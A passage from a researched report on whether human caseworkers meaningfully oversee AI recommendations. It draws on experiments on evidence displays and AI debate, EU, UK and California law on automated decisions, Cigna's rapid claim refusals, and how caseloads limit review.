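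Participants later rated their sense of control at 6.19 out of 7 with the tool and 2.50 with the PDF. The researchers acknowledge that perceived control is different from detecting errors, which they did not measure. They had checked the tool's content beforehand and planted no mistakes in it. The tool could also present a case from the prosecution's or the defence's perspective, which is close to offering several framings. Participants liked this feature (5.50 out of 7), but the researchers did not test its effect separately.

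Links to sources help people judge for themselves only if they open them. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study in which people clicked on at least one source only 22% to 28% of the time. In the paper's own experiment, 208 people assessed an AI's fact-checks and could open the evidence within the same window. They consistently named the evidence as the most useful information, but opened it less often when the AI also gave a written explanation. An explanation may therefore draw attention away from the evidence needed to check it.

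In a pilot, Warren and colleagues also found that people asked whether a claim was true or false often read the evidence and ignored the AI. The researchers wanted to study how people evaluate AI, so they instead asked whether to use the AI's prediction or do more research, and added a time limit. The pilot was tiny, but it suggests that caseworkers might check the file more often if asked "What should happen to this claimant?" rather than "Approve this recommendation?".

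Source links can't reveal an omission, however, because a fact that the summary leaves out has no link.

### Evidence without a recommendation

The computer scientist Tim Miller calls the usual kind of AI support "recommend and defend", because the system gives an answer and then justifies it. His alternative is evaluative AI, which Yin, Miller and colleagues define in *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI* (2026) as presenting competing hypotheses, with evidence for and against each, instead of a single recommendation. In an example from *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) about a suspicious mark on the skin, the system would rule out unlikely conditions, then set out the evidence on several plausible ones and leave the diagnosis to the doctor.

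*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* reports an experiment in which 290 people looked at sets of 16 words and decided whether a given theme was present, sometimes with an AI that was right 70% of the time. Some people got a recommendation, some got a recommendation with extra material, and some got only evidence to explore. Accuracy did not differ reliably between the groups, including people with no AI. The evidence-only group took longest, at 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 for people who got a plain recommendation.

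The groups did differ in how much evidence they wanted before deciding that a theme was present. People who got a recommendation needed less than people with no AI, even when they could also explore alternative interpretations. People who got only evidence needed almost as much as people with no AI. This suggests that the recommendation itself leads people to accept less evidence, and that adding alternatives doesn't undo the effect. But by a rough calculation, the difference between the evidence-only group and the plain-recommendation group could be chance. Needing less evidence can also be an improvement, since people with no AI were very cautious and people who need less evidence miss fewer real themes. In the benefits office, it would be worse if caseworkers came to need less evidence before stopping someone's benefit.

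Whether evaluative AI helps with framing depends on who supplies the hypotheses. If the system lists stopping the benefit, cutting it and suspecting fraud, the evidence for and against each will still be about lateness. Miller, quoted in *A Beautiful Mind* (2025), also wants AI to provide "evidence to support or refute human judgements". A caseworker could then type "the claimant had a good reason for the delay" and ask what in the file bears on it. That would let the caseworker go outside the AI's framing, but only if they had thought of that possibility.

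### AI that argues the other side

Another design shows people two opposing accounts. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views on Covid-19 and half with sceptical ones, to judge whether claims about the disease were true. In some sessions, two copies of GPT-4o argued opposite sides over three rounds, and the person could question either. In others, a single copy argued for one side, and that side was correct about half the time.

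Accuracy rose from 63.2% before the debates to 70.1% afterwards. With the single adviser, it went from 61.4% to 60.0%. Among people with mainstream views, accuracy was much higher after debate than after the single adviser (71.1% against 55.9%). The difference among sceptics (69.0% against 64.3%) could be due to chance. People with mainstream views were also less likely to give up a correct answer after debate than after the single adviser.

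This comparison favours debate because the single adviser was so unreliable. The published breakdown implies that people were correct about 84% of the time when the single adviser argued for the truth and 37% when it argued against it. If people responded the same way to a better adviser, an adviser that was right more than about 70% of the time would lead to more correct answers than a debate. Debate is therefore most useful where an office has reason to doubt the AI, or where mistakes are serious enough to justify the time, which was about 11 minutes per session.

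The debaters also argued over a fixed question, whether a claim was true. Two systems could argue about whether six weeks is too late without either mentioning the hospital. None of these trials tested the closest equivalent for framings, which would be to ask one system for the strongest account in the claimant's favour and another for the strongest account against, without giving either a list of options.

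Opposition from an AI can help in other ways when people decide as a group. In *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), an AI played devil's advocate in group discussions. One junior member said it made them feel less alone in disagreeing, while another doubted it was worth the effort if the group would decide the same way regardless.

### AI that asks questions

An assistant that asks questions leaves the answer to the person, but the trials so far are discouraging. *Engaging with AI* (Chen, Luo and Sra, 2025) compared six kinds of support for choosing meals to manage diabetes, with 18 people using each. Questions that prompted people to reflect on the AI's suggestion did not reliably improve their accuracy, though with groups this small, only a large improvement would have been clear. The researchers think the extra effort and scrutiny reduced trust.

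*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing a framing. An AI's plan for a task shows how it has understood the task, and a bad plan can lead to a polished but unsuitable draft. In the experiment, 214 people reviewed plans and drafts for five writing tasks, with an error planted in the plan for three of them. Some people had to identify an assumption behind a step in the plan, some had to consider what would happen if an important step failed or changed, and others did both or neither.

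In the simple comparison, people who looked for assumptions missed fewer errors than people who answered the "what if" questions, but not reliably fewer than people who answered no questions. After the researchers adjusted for differences between participants and tasks, people who looked for assumptions had lower odds of giving accurate feedback than people who answered no questions. The paper recommends asking about assumptions, but these conflicting analyses don't give an office much reason to do so. Participants found the "what if" questions more helpful.

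Questions about the problem itself might work better than questions about the AI's output, which the diabetes and writing experiments used. *Can AI-Assisted Inquiry Enhance Students' Decision-Making Skills in Socio-Scientific Issues?* (2026) describes an assistant that takes this approach with students. It asks for evidence, raises perspectives they have missed and refuses to decide for them. A button with the question "What might explain the delay?" would likewise focus the caseworker on the problem.

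### A different screen for the caseworker

The table shows a redesign of the caseworker's screen that uses only measures with at least some experimental support. Nobody has shown that any of these measures helps people notice a bad framing.

| Change to the screen | Support | Untested for framings |
|---|---|---|
| It asks "What should happen to this claimant?", with no option ticked or recommended | People wanted less evidence when they had a recommendation (*Same Performance, Hidden Bias*); a very small pilot on the wording (Warren and colleagues) | Whether caseworkers look beyond the summary |
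| It shows evidence for and against each option, and the caseworker can add an option | Evidence alone left people's standards close to those of people without AI, with no gain in accuracy (*Same Performance, Hidden Bias*) | Whether caseworkers add options that the list omits |
| Each sentence of the summary opens its source alongside | Faster reading (*JudgmentLens*); people valued evidence they could open easily (Warren and colleagues) | Whether caseworkers find omissions |
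| The caseworker writes the reason, and the AI's draft is gone | Students accepted fewer flawed suggestions (Tao and colleagues) | Whether writing a reason exposes a wrong question |
| Before a benefit stops, an AI argues the claimant's side | Debate beat a single unreliable adviser (Rahman and colleagues) | Whether it brings in facts that the summary omits |

For the late report, the options would now include accepting it. To support that option with evidence, the system would have to search the file for a reason for the delay, and the doctor's letter is the obvious one. The caseworker could open the letter beside the summary and consider whether the hospital stay excuses the delay. They would then have to explain their decision in their own words, and the hospital stay would be harder to leave out once they had read about it.

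The screen leaves out longer explanations, enforced waiting and questions about the AI's reasoning. The caseworker also doesn't have to record an answer in every case before seeing the summary, because the evidence for this step is mixed and it means reading the whole file. Requiring it in a random sample of cases would still be worthwhile, since it would show the office how much the AI changes people's decisions. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that making independent assessments may also help preserve skill.

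In the trials, showing evidence without a recommendation added about 20 seconds to a decision, as did each written reason. Real files would probably take longer. An opposing argument could take several minutes, so the redesign uses one only before a benefit stops. These changes wouldn't help if the caseworker's targets left no time for them.

The main weakness of the redesign is that the same AI may produce the summary, the evidence and the claimant's side. If it treats medical letters as irrelevant, all three could miss the hospital stay. As a simple safeguard, the screen could list every document in the file and mark those the summary doesn't cite. The caseworker would then see that the doctor's letter was not cited and could decide whether to open it. This safeguard has no experimental support yet, so the office should test it separately.

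The office could test the redesign by randomly assigning caseworkers to the old screen or the new one and showing both groups the same mix of complete summaries and summaries that omit an important fact. If 40% of caseworkers found the missing fact with the old screen, the office would need about 100 caseworkers in each group to detect a rise to 60%.

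## What do laws require of the human decision-maker?

Data protection laws in the EU, Britain and California have special rules for automated decisions, which don't apply if a person was really involved in the decision. The EU's AI Act instead makes human oversight a duty in itself. Under either approach, someone has to judge whether the person was really involved or only signed off.

### When a score counts as the decision

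Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects (quoted in ICO's *Rights related to automated decision making including profiling*). The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents.

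Under guidelines that European regulators adopted in 2018, an office cannot avoid the rules on "solely" automated decisions just by having someone click "approve". For a review to count, the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019) describes similar advice that reviewers should check recommendations and not "routinely" apply them.

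In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice considered a loan refusal that came after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave the lender a poor score for the applicant. SCHUFA argued that it only produced scores and that lenders made the decisions. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it, in wording quoted by the law firm Michalsons. Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* points out that the court also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so people don't have to invoke it.

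Verfassungsblog (2023), a blog on constitutional law, gives two of the court's reasons. First, the German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to refusal "in almost all cases". Second, treating only the lender as making a decision would have left a gap in protection. The agency would not have owed the applicant an explanation of the score under the rules on automated decisions, and the lender could not have given one because it didn't know how the agency had calculated the score.

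The ruling matters for the benefits office because a person's signature does not settle who or what made the decision. If caseworkers approve almost every recommendation, a court might treat the recommendation as the decision. It is less clear how a court would treat the summary, which contains no score. A caseworker who reads only the summary relies on it as heavily as possible, but may still choose any of the three options.

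"Almost all cases" is also an agreement rate, so it has the same weakness as the override rate. If an AI is right 98% of the time, caseworkers who judge every file well will follow it in almost all cases. To distinguish them from those who approve its output without judging it, a court would need evidence of how caseworkers reach their decisions.

In August 2026, the Dutch regulator fined Uber €824,990,000, partly for breaking Article 22 by automatically suspending drivers whom it suspected of fraud or whose customer ratings were low. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, the case began with complaints from 171 French drivers and concerned events between 2018 and 2022. Uber has appealed. *Dutch data regulator fines Uber nearly $1B over driver treatment, account suspensions* (Biçer, 2026) reports that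 Uber called the fine disproportionate and said that people are now involved in such decisions. Because the regulator found the suspensions fully automated, the case does not settle how much a person must do for a decision not to count as fully automated.

### What the EU AI Act asks of overseers

The AI Act regulates "high-risk" systems most heavily, including those that public authorities use to grant, reduce or reclaim benefits. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) marks the latest amendments in the text. Article 14 requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to oversight must be able to:

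- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for faults
- remain aware of automation bias, which the Act describes as a tendency to rely or over-rely on the output automatically
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation or stop it safely.

The law names a psychological bias, which is unusual, but it only requires enabling people to "remain aware" of that bias. The experiments on warnings suggest that awareness often isn't enough.

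Article 26 also requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. "Support" could include time, but the Act doesn't specify this, so a supplier could provide every control Article 14 calls for and the office could still set a target of 60 cases a day.

Article 14 has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd against a database. Nobody may act on a match unless at least two competent people have separately verified it. The second check adds little if the same resemblance misleads both people, just as extra reviewers add little when they all rely on one summary. EU or national law can also waive the second check where it would be disproportionate for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum, which are some of the most likely uses of the technology.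 Even when two people check a match, that doesn't involve asking whether the police are looking for the right person.

The Act's treatment of framing may depend on a different provision, Article 6. Under it, a system on the high-risk list can avoid that classification if it poses no significant risk, for example because it only performs a "preparatory task" for someone else's assessment. A supplier might argue that summarising a file is a preparatory task. That argument would be weak for the tool in the benefits office, which also ranks options, and the exemption never covers a system that profiles people. It could be stronger for a tool that only summarises, even though the summary could determine what the case seems to be about. The supplier would still have to document its reasoning, and authorities could ask to see it.

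None of these oversight duties applies yet, because *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them.

| Kind of high-risk system | Articles 14 and 26 apply from |
|---|---|
| Listed uses such as benefits, hiring and credit | 2 December 2027 |
| Safety components of regulated products, and some products themselves | 2 August 2028 |
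| Systems for public authorities already in use before the relevant date | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

A benefits agency in the EU that installed its system in November 2027 and made no significant design changes could therefore wait until August 2030 to comply. The same regulation weakened organisations' existing duty to ensure that staff had sufficient "AI literacy". They now have to take measures to support its development. Xie and Cullen (2025) had already complained in *Beyond Procedural Compliance* that laws assume people can oversee AI but provide no way for them to develop that ability.

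### "Meaningful human involvement" in Britain

Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since rewritten Article 22, with effect from 5 February 2026. Section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider how far the decision relies on profiling (using personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone). In *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, Erskine-Fox describes a shift from a general ban with exceptions to a system that permits automated decisions with safeguards.

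Tighter limits still apply to sensitive data, including health data. A solely automated decision based even partly on such data needs either explicit consent or both a substantial public interest and a contractual or legal basis. The doctor's letter in the claimant's file is health data, but if the AI read it and left it out of the summary, lawyers could argue over whether the decision was based on it.

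The Act doesn't define "meaningful", but ministers can make regulations, with Parliament's approval, to specify which cases count. The same Act sets a much weaker test for the intelligence services. Their decisions fall outside the rules on "entirely automated" processing if a person has an opportunity to accept, reject or influence them. This test requires only formal agency, so a caseworker who just clicks "approve" would meet it.

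The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, explains its view of the stricter test in *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). A reviewer should:

- assess the decision at a point when this can affect the outcome
- be able to influence the outcome
- have the discretion and authority to change it
- have suitable training and qualifications
- take into account the relevant data and factors behind the decision.

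The reviewer should do all this for every decision, so spot checks aren't enough. The organisation should also record how the reviewer was involved. The ICO published this guidance as a draft for consultation in March 2026. Mondaq's *The UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code* reported that a final version was due in the summer, and that a statutory code, which courts would have to take into account, was not expected to take effect until 2027.

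The ICO reports in *Meaningful human involvement* that most employers it engaged with believed their recruitment software only supported human decisions, but the evidence indicated that they were using it to make solely automated ones. In one case study, the software labelled candidates red, amber or green. The hiring manager had been trained to review everyone, but concentrated on the green candidates and only glanced at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO concluded that the red candidates' rejections were solely automated, even though a person had clicked the button. A manager using the same software could therefore be meaningfully involved in some candidates' cases but not others.

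This standard is demanding about effort but less so about framing. In one of the ICO's examples of meaningful involvement, a clocking-in system flags an employee's repeated lateness, and a manager reviews the data and decides to issue a warning. Nothing in the example requires the manager to ask why the employee was late. The caseworker could likewise study the dates carefully, accept that the case is about lateness and satisfy at least the wording of all five criteria. The fifth refers to the data and factors "on which the decision was based", which need not include a letter that the summary omitted.

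### California's definition

California's rules apply to businesses, not to public benefits offices, and cover significant decisions about matters such as jobs, loans and housing. They regulate technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making, meaning that a business uses the technology's output to decide without human involvement. According to the law firms Faegre Drinker (2025) and Littler, human involvement requires a person who knows how to interpret and use the output, analyses it along with any other relevant information, and has the authority to make or change the decision. Businesses already using such technology have until 1 January 2027 to comply.

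The phrase "any other relevant information" could do more to counter an AI's framing than the wording of the British criteria, because a reviewer who analysed only the AI's summary would arguably fail the test if the file also contained relevant documents. However, the rule doesn't specify how hard a reviewer has to look or who decides what is relevant.

Earlier drafts of California's rules would have covered much more. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *CPPA Draft Risk Assessment and Automated Decisionmaking Technology Regulations* included technology that "substantially facilitates" human decisions, for example by producing output that a person uses as a key factor. That would probably have covered a summary that a reviewer relied on, even if the reviewer then thought hard about the decision. The agency's *Proposed Text of Regulations* (2024) still included technology that facilitates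 decisions, but the final rules do not (Bloomberg Government, *California’s ADMT Regulations Reshape the AI Business Landscape*).

Littler advises employers that they can exempt a tool from the rules entirely by meaningfully involving people, though this may be impractical when AI ranks thousands of applicants for a few jobs. The definition thus gives businesses a reason to provide meaningful review, but also to describe whatever review they have as meaningful.

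### What the affected person can demand

If a decision is solely automated, the British Act gives the claimant four safeguards: information about the decision, a chance to make representations, human intervention and a way to contest the result. In its draft guidance *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), the ICO adds that a reviewer should have access to the original facts and consider any new evidence from the claimant. The organisation normally has one month to respond. The GDPR provides similar rights when an automated decision is based on a contract or consent. If the decision is based on a law, that law must contain suitable safeguards. In California, businesses must let people opt out or, in some cases, appeal to a qualified person, according to the law firm Coblentz.

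These rights apply only to automated decisions, so a claimant loses them once a caseworker is meaningfully involved. If the caseworker reviewed the case diligently but accepted the wrong framing, the claimant would have fewer rights under data protection law than if nobody had reviewed it. Other law may fill the gap. In Britain, a benefit claimant can ask for the decision to be reconsidered and then appeal to an independent tribunal, which can consider the whole case afresh.

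Article 86 of the AI Act covers decisions that people make based on a high-risk system's output. Someone who believes that such a decision has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights can ask for a clear explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. The article does not give them a right to human review. The 2026 amendments did not postpone Article 86, but people can probably make little use of it before December 2027, when the rules defining most high-risk systems begin to apply.

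An explanation of an automated decision may not reveal what the system's framing left out. In *CK v Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU held that people can demand an explanation of how an automated system actually used their data. It suggested that telling them how far different data would have changed the result might be adequate. For the late report, that might be "you would have kept your benefit if you had declared your earnings five weeks earlier". This kind of explanation changes only the data the system used, so it can't show the importance of data the system ignored. Similarly, the ICO wants organisations to understand why their systems rejected any alternatives they considered, but that doesn't cover options the systems never considered.

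Yet the claimant knows they were in hospital, so they may notice the omission immediately. If the explanation lists what the office took into account, they can see that the stay is missing and send in the doctor's letter again. The right to make representations can therefore let a claimant challenge the framing, even though the laws don't mention framing, provided that the reviewer may reopen the question and not just recheck the dates. But this relies on the claimant to act, and they may be ill, may not understand the office's letter or may not know that a good reason would have counted. It would also do little for someone whose case depends on a rule they have never heard of.

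### Do these rules ask for the impossible?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies and criticized the whole approach. Some of the policies restrict solely automated decisions, some require that people keep discretion to depart from an algorithm, and some require "meaningful" oversight.

The argument has two steps. First, the policies assume that people can notice and correct an algorithm's mistakes, but the evidence suggests that they mostly can't. People defer to wrong advice and override right advice, and neither explanations nor training reliably fixes this. Second, an ineffective safeguard can be worse than none, because it makes a flawed system look acceptable. An agency can answer criticism of its algorithm by pointing to the person who makes the final decision, and that person gets the blame when something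 goes wrong.

*State v. Loomis* (2016) fits the second step. The Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a commercial risk score when sentencing, although the company that made the score kept its method secret. The court required written warnings about the score's limits and relied on judges to weigh it against other factors. It did not require evidence that judges given such warnings would weigh the score well.

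Green proposes shifting the burden to institutions. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to show empirically that it suits the decision and that the planned human oversight works. The public would then review this justification, and the agency would need democratic approval to proceed. For the benefits office, the evidence could come from seeded cases. If the AI is wrong in 5% of cases and caseworkers wrongly override 3% of its right answers, they must catch more than 57% of its errors for their review to improve accuracy. The office would have to show this before the AI affected any real claimant's payments.

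The first step of Green's argument has held up well, though less so where people are better than the AI at the task. It supports different remedies depending on why review fails. If caseworkers miss errors because they have only ten minutes per file, the law could require more time, but if they would still miss them with an hour, giving them a right to override won't help.

The best defence of oversight rules starts with what would happen without them. An employer with no duty to involve anyone would not necessarily collect Green's evidence, and might instead reject the red candidates automatically to save the manager's time. The rules also give regulators something to enforce. The ICO could call the glance at the red candidates "rubber-stamping" only because the law requires more than a click. Spatola worries that policymakers may confuse a human's presence with human judgment, but the ICO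 distinguishes the two in its case study.

Gaube and colleagues add that the law shouldn't depend on one reviewer catching every error. They divide oversight into layers, in which a person can correct individual outputs, developers can watch for patterns over weeks, and compliance officers can enforce the rules. Someone comparing 500 successful appeals would very likely notice that the summaries omit doctors' letters, even if a caseworker never does. Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe, so it can be found to fail. Like Green, they worry that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control and leave people responsible for harm they can't prevent.

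This defence justifies keeping the rules and is compatible with Green's demand for evidence, but it doesn't meet that demand. None of the four laws expressly requires an organisation to measure how many errors its reviewers catch. Adding that requirement would have drawbacks. Tests go out of date whenever a supplier changes its model, and a long approval process could keep a poor manual system running while a better one waits. But these are reasons to keep tests short and repeat them, and a few hundred seeded cases would cost little compared with a national system that decides millions of cases.

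### The laws compared

The table compares the laws with the five conditions for a decision to be a person's own. The GDPR column includes the 2018 guidelines and the SCHUFA ruling, and the British column includes the ICO's draft guidance. Neither the guidelines nor the draft guidance is binding in the way the laws are.

| | GDPR, Article 22 | EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 (not yet applicable) | UK Act of 2025 | California's rules |
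|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Reviewer should consider all relevant data | Means to interpret the output; no express right to the whole file | Data and factors behind the decision | Output and other relevant information |
| Competence | Enough to change the decision | Competence and training required | Suitable training and qualifications | Must know how to interpret and use the output |
| Time | Not mentioned | Not mentioned, unless "support" includes it | Review must come before the decision takes effect; no minimum | Not mentioned |
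| Authority | To change the decision | To disregard, override or reverse the output, or stop the system | To change the decision | To make or change the decision |
| Responsiveness to reasons | Courts may ask how strongly the outcome follows a score | Overseers must be able to intervene; no test of whether they do so correctly | Active review in every case, with a record | Reviewer must analyse the information |
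| The AI's framing | Not mentioned; "all relevant data" could reach omissions | Not mentioned | Not mentioned; claimants can add facts after an automated decision | Not mentioned; "other relevant information" could reach omissions |

All four laws deal with the decision-maker's authority, which is the easiest condition to write into a job description, and none sets a minimum time. The authority they cover is mostly over the result. The caseworker may reject "stop the benefit", but no provision expressly requires that they be able to add "accept the late report" to the list of options or see which documents the summary left out.

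## What must an organisation provide so that reviewers can question and redirect?

The law doesn't specify how long a review should take, so each organisation decides how much time its reviewers get, usually by setting a caseload. In an eight-hour day, a caseworker with 50 cases has 9.6 minutes for each, and one with 500 has just under a minute. Reading the claimant's 4,000-word file takes 16 minutes at 250 words a minute, and deciding what to do about it takes perhaps another four.

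| Cases a day | Time for each | Words the caseworker can read | Share of the file |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 20 minutes | 4,000, with 4 minutes left to decide | 100% |
| 50 | 9.6 minutes | 2,400 | 60% |
| 100 | 4.8 minutes | 1,200 | 30% |
| 500 | 58 seconds | 240 | 6% |

With 500 cases, reading the 150-word summary takes 36 of the 58 seconds, leaving 22 for the options, the drafted reason and the decision. The caseworker has no time to open the doctor's letter, so they can judge only the summary. With 50 cases they could read a little over half of the file, so it matters a lot whether the screen shows them which documents the summary left out. The actual time per case would be shorter, because these figures don't account for breaks, phone calls or meetings.

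### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

The American health insurer Cigna provides a well-documented case of review in name only, though the software involved was much simpler than a language model. Many US states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer refuses it on medical grounds. In 2023, ProPublica reported from internal records that Cigna's doctors had refused more than 300,000 claims over two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

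The system, PxDx (short for "procedure to diagnosis"), checks the test or treatment on a bill against a list of diagnoses for which Cigna considers it necessary. If the patient's diagnosis isn't on the list, the claim goes into a batch of refusals for a doctor to sign. Former employees told ProPublica that the doctors saw no patient records, and one said "it takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time."

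Properly reviewing the claims, instead of refusing them without opening the files, would probably have cost Cigna more than the refusals saved. According to former executives, the usual process, in which a nurse and then a doctor handled a refusal, could cost a few hundred dollars. In 2014, Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the list, which it went on to do. It estimated that it would refuse more than 17,800 claims a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 a claim.

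Cigna disputes ProPublica's account, saying that PxDx covers about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, that patients have already had the treatment before the claim is checked, and that it automatically pays 94% of the claims it checks this way. Doctors can correct the diagnosis code on a refused claim and resubmit it. Cigna also denies that PxDx involves algorithms or AI. PxDx is not AI in the current sense, but a procedure for matching codes is an algorithm in the ordinary sense. Cigna maintains that its medical directors, who are doctors on its staff, review the mismatched claims, but it gave no figure in its reply for how long they take.

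Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023, and the *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (US District Court for the Eastern District of California, 2025) allowed part of the case to go ahead. The patients' insurance plans promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary. The judge held that Cigna could not read this as letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". At this stage a court assumes the allegations are true, so the ruling is not a finding about what Cigna did. Three of the six plaintiffs could not pursue the claims about PxDx because they did not rebut Cigna's evidence that it had not used PxDx on their bills.

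The case is still undecided. On 30 October 2026, the patients asked the court to let them sue on behalf of 3 million people, according to *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* (Hoff, 2026). In a *Joint Stipulation* (2026), both sides proposed giving Cigna until 11 January 2027 to oppose the request. A similar class action is under way in Connecticut.

### Fewer cases, a sample or open automation

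Suppose the benefits office receives 500 cases a day and has five caseworkers. At 20 minutes a case, they can read 120 a day. Reading all 500 would take 21 caseworkers. If the office insisted on full reading without hiring anyone, the backlog would grow by 380 cases a day. After 20 working days, 7,600 people would be waiting, and clearing those cases alone would take the five caseworkers another 63 working days. For a claimant who needs a first payment to cover the rent, that delay could be worse than a mistake.

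The office could instead choose which 120 files to read. If 80 of the day's recommendations would stop someone's benefit, the caseworkers could read all 80, plus 40 drawn at random from the other 420, and let the remaining 380 take effect unread. They should pick the serious cases by what would happen to the claimant, not by the AI's estimate of difficulty, because a system that overlooks a doctor's letter will probably also rate the case as simple.

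The office can use the random cases to estimate how often the system makes mistakes. Caseworkers would read about 800 of them in a month. If 5% of summaries left out an important fact and the caseworkers spotted every omission, the office's estimate would probably fall between 3.5% and 6.5%, which is precise enough to show that a software update had doubled the rate. But the sample doesn't help people whose cases go unread, and about 19 of those 380 cases each day would have the same fault.

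A third choice is for the office to automate the decision, tell claimants that a machine made it, and move its caseworkers to appeals. Claimants keep the legal rights they would lose if a person were meaningfully involved, and no caseworker pretends to have read the file. *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI*, a column in The Straits Times, similarly argues that "the illusion of human control can be more dangerous than its clear absence".

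Most people don't appeal. In one internal document, Cigna estimated that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx refusal. In Medicare Advantage, the private insurance plans within America's Medicare programme, insurers refused 3.2 million requests for advance approval in 2023. Patients appealed about 12% of the refusals and won more than 80% of those appeals, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, a newsletter article critical of insurers. People with strong cases may be more likely to appeal, so the refusals that nobody appealed were probably sounder. But if even one in five of those was wrong, about 560,000 wrong refusals stood, compared with roughly 310,000 that appeals reversed.

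An appeal can also repeat the original framing. ProPublica describes a patient whose doctor suspected a vitamin D deficiency and ordered a $350 blood test, which confirmed it. Cigna refused to pay. When the patient appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because the records showed no earlier deficiency, though the patient probably could not have documented one without a test. An outside reviewer then examined the medical record and found that the test had been justified, but by then seven months had passed.

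A good appeal therefore needs someone outside the original process who starts from the file. The first letter should list the facts behind the decision, so the claimant can spot an omission. The office should keep paying until it decides the appeal, and it should reopen some refusals that nobody contested.

With five caseworkers, reading the 80 serious cases and a sample seems the best of these choices. A single caseworker would have only 58 seconds for each of the 500 cases. If the office instead automated openly and 12% of the 80 claimants who lost their benefit appealed, that caseworker could spend about 48 minutes on each appeal. Even if clearer letters raised the share to 30%, there would be 20 minutes for each, enough for a full reading. With one caseworker, open automation is therefore better than review in name only, provided that claimants really can appeal.

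### What other fields have tried

Mitchell and colleagues list organisational measures for people who oversee AI agents. They point out that several, including breaks, planted errors and audits, don't rely on the reviewer's judgment in the moment, so they should keep working when that judgment slips. Much of the evidence comes from other kinds of work.

An organisation would need to keep oversight away from people who benefit when the AI's output is approved, and drop targets that reward volume. The evidence for separating these roles comes more from examples of bad incentives than from trials. For example, naviHealth, a UnitedHealth subsidiary, uses an algorithm to predict how long patients need rehabilitation. HEALTH CARE un-covered reports that naviHealth set a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1% of the algorithm's prediction, and that staff who missed it risked discipline. If that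 target applied to each patient, someone reviewing a 20-day prediction could have extended the stay by less than five hours without missing it.

Volume targets have a clearer record. Rucker and Armstrong (2024), in *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her*, describe a monthly spreadsheet that gave each medical director a score. This was for work other than PxDx, including requests to approve treatment in advance, to which Cigna assigned four minutes each. The journalists worked out a formula that gave exactly the right score for 87% of the doctors:

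score = (number of cases × minutes assigned to each) / minutes worked

The score divides the total time allotted for a doctor's cases by the time she spends on them. A doctor who spends eight minutes on each four-minute case scores 50%, however many mistakes she catches, because the formula doesn't measure whether her decisions are right. Debby Day, a medical director with a low score, said she found serious errors in the files that nurses prepared for her. In one, a nurse had recommended refusing a neck ultrasound as unnecessary, but the patient had injured a hip. Cigna put Day on an improvement plan that required a score of at least 70%, which means averaging under six minutes on four-minute cases.

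Cigna called Day a "disgruntled former employee", said the journalists' copy of the spreadsheet was inaccurate, and denied that pay depended on how quickly doctors handled cases. But in a 2019 email, Day's manager had listed transaction volume among the factors behind raises and bonuses. The pharmacy chain Walgreens removed speed from its pharmacists' performance reviews in 2022, after some pharmacists alleged that it could lead to dangerous mistakes. This shows that a large employer can manage without speed targets, but it isn't evidence that dropping them reduces errors.

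Airport security offers evidence on breaks. CASRA (2018), a Swiss centre for security research, reports that performance often declines within 30 minutes when people watch for something that rarely appears. In one study of airport screeners with a high workload, it fell after ten minutes. The EU lets screeners inspect X-ray images for only 20 minutes at a time, although *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* notes that researchers know little about how performance changes over a session. A caseworker finishes one file in 20 minutes, so copying the rule would mean a break after every case. Planting errors at different times of day would make more sense, because it would show when caseworkers begin to miss more of them.

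Mitchell and colleagues also suggest rotating people between assisted and unassisted versions of a task, and having them regularly do the underlying work without AI. Airlines similarly encourage pilots to fly by hand now and then to maintain their skills. For case files this is only a proposal, and the evidence that reviewers lose skill is mixed, but it would take little time. A caseworker with 50 cases a day who decided two of them from the file alone, at 20 minutes each, would still have 9.2 minutes for each of the others.

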